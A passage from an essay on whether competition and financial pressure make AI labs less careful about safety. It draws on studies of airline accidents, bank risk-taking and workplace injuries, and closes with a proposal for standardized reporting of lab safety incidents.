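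Airlines don't seem to have stayed safe by competing for cautious passengers. Savage, a transport researcher at Northwestern University, argues that market failures explain why airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. Rose points to one likely failure, that an airline may know much more about its own safety than passengers do. Likewise, a lab may know much more about its own safety than its customers do.

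### Competition and risk in banking

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risk. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American banks got into serious trouble in the 1980s after decades of stability. When competition is weak, a bank's license, or charter, is valuable because it lets the bank earn high profits for years. The bank would lose those profits if it failed, so it has a reason to be careful. Deposit insurance weakens other restraints on risk, because the insurer pays depositors if the bank fails and, at the time, charged risky and safe banks the same rate.

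Keeley tested whether competition leads banks to take more risk, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital to absorb losses. Interest rates and regulations also changed a lot in those years, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate.

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) showed that the opposite can happen in theory. Their argument is about the bank's borrowers, who choose how much risk to take after they have seen the interest rate. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between a safe project, with a 95% chance of returning $130, and a risky one, with a 70% chance of returning $137. It repays nothing if the project fails. Its expected profit is:

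| Amount owed | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | $23.75 | $22.40 |
| $115 | $14.25 | $15.40 |

In theory, competition between banks lowers interest rates, so borrowers take fewer risks and the banks lose less money on bad loans. For example, a business chooses the safe project when it owes $105 and the risky one when it owes $115. How much the effect matters depends on how freely borrowers can choose their risks.

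For AI, these two arguments concern competition at different levels. A lab resembles Boyd and De Nicolò's borrower because it has to pay its suppliers before its owners earn anything, so more competition among chip makers and cloud providers would reduce what it owes and could make it more careful. It also resembles Keeley's bank because it has future profits to protect. More competition among labs would reduce those profits and could make it less careful. Cheaper chips could therefore improve safety by reducing what labs owe, but could harm it if they also increase competition among labs.

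Rose's estimate gives a rough idea of how the effects of cheaper compute and new competition balance. As in the earlier example, a 30% cut in the compute bill adds 15 percentage points to the margin of a lab that spends half its revenue on compute. For an average airline in Rose's sample, a gain of that size would mean about 14% fewer accidents. In the earlier example of four labs sharing a market, one new lab took away 60% of the gain from cheaper compute. The margin would then rise by only 6 points, which corresponds to about 6% fewer accidents, and a second new lab would remove the rest of the gain.

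The new labs might also make existing ones hurry more. The garage study suggests that an extra competitor matters most when a firm has few, and frontier labs already have several. But a new lab that competed directly for the same customers or the same breakthrough could still have a large effect.

### How AI labs differ

OpenAI keeps operating with losses far outside the range of Rose's airline data. An airline that lost as much relative to its revenue would soon stop flying. Cohn and Wardlaw's measures are more useful here because they track whether a company can get the money it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both still have large reserves, so the studies of financial distress predict little effect on their present behavior.

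Airlines, factories and banks also face stronger outside checks than AI labs do. Inspectors visit them, insurers charge them more if they are careless, and investigators examine serious accidents. Such checks may be why large airlines remained safe in lean years. AI labs have money, like large airlines, but they have more freedom to set their own safety standards, as small airlines may have had. If a frontier lab did run short of cash, the results for large airlines would probably understate the risk to safety.

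Workplace injuries also differ from an AI catastrophe in who is harmed and who pays. Employers pay for injuries to their own workers through compensation, lost work and higher wages. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company roughly $99,000, yet companies had more injuries when money was tight. A lab would pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe that hurt millions of outsiders, so it has less reason to protect its safety budget. Caskey and Ozel's finding on compensation costs suggests that making labs pay for harm would help, provided they could afford to.

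The worst accidents at AI labs may also be too rare to study this way. Detecting a 7% difference in accident rates between two equal groups of companies takes roughly 5,000 accidents. Even with several serious AI accidents a year, economists would need centuries to collect that many, and a single catastrophe could matter more than all the others together. Failed safety tests, security breaches and shortened evaluations are more frequent. If labs had to report them in a standard form, researchers could compare them with the labs' finances, as Rose did with airline incidents. They would have to watch for the same bias, since the most careful lab might report the most problems.
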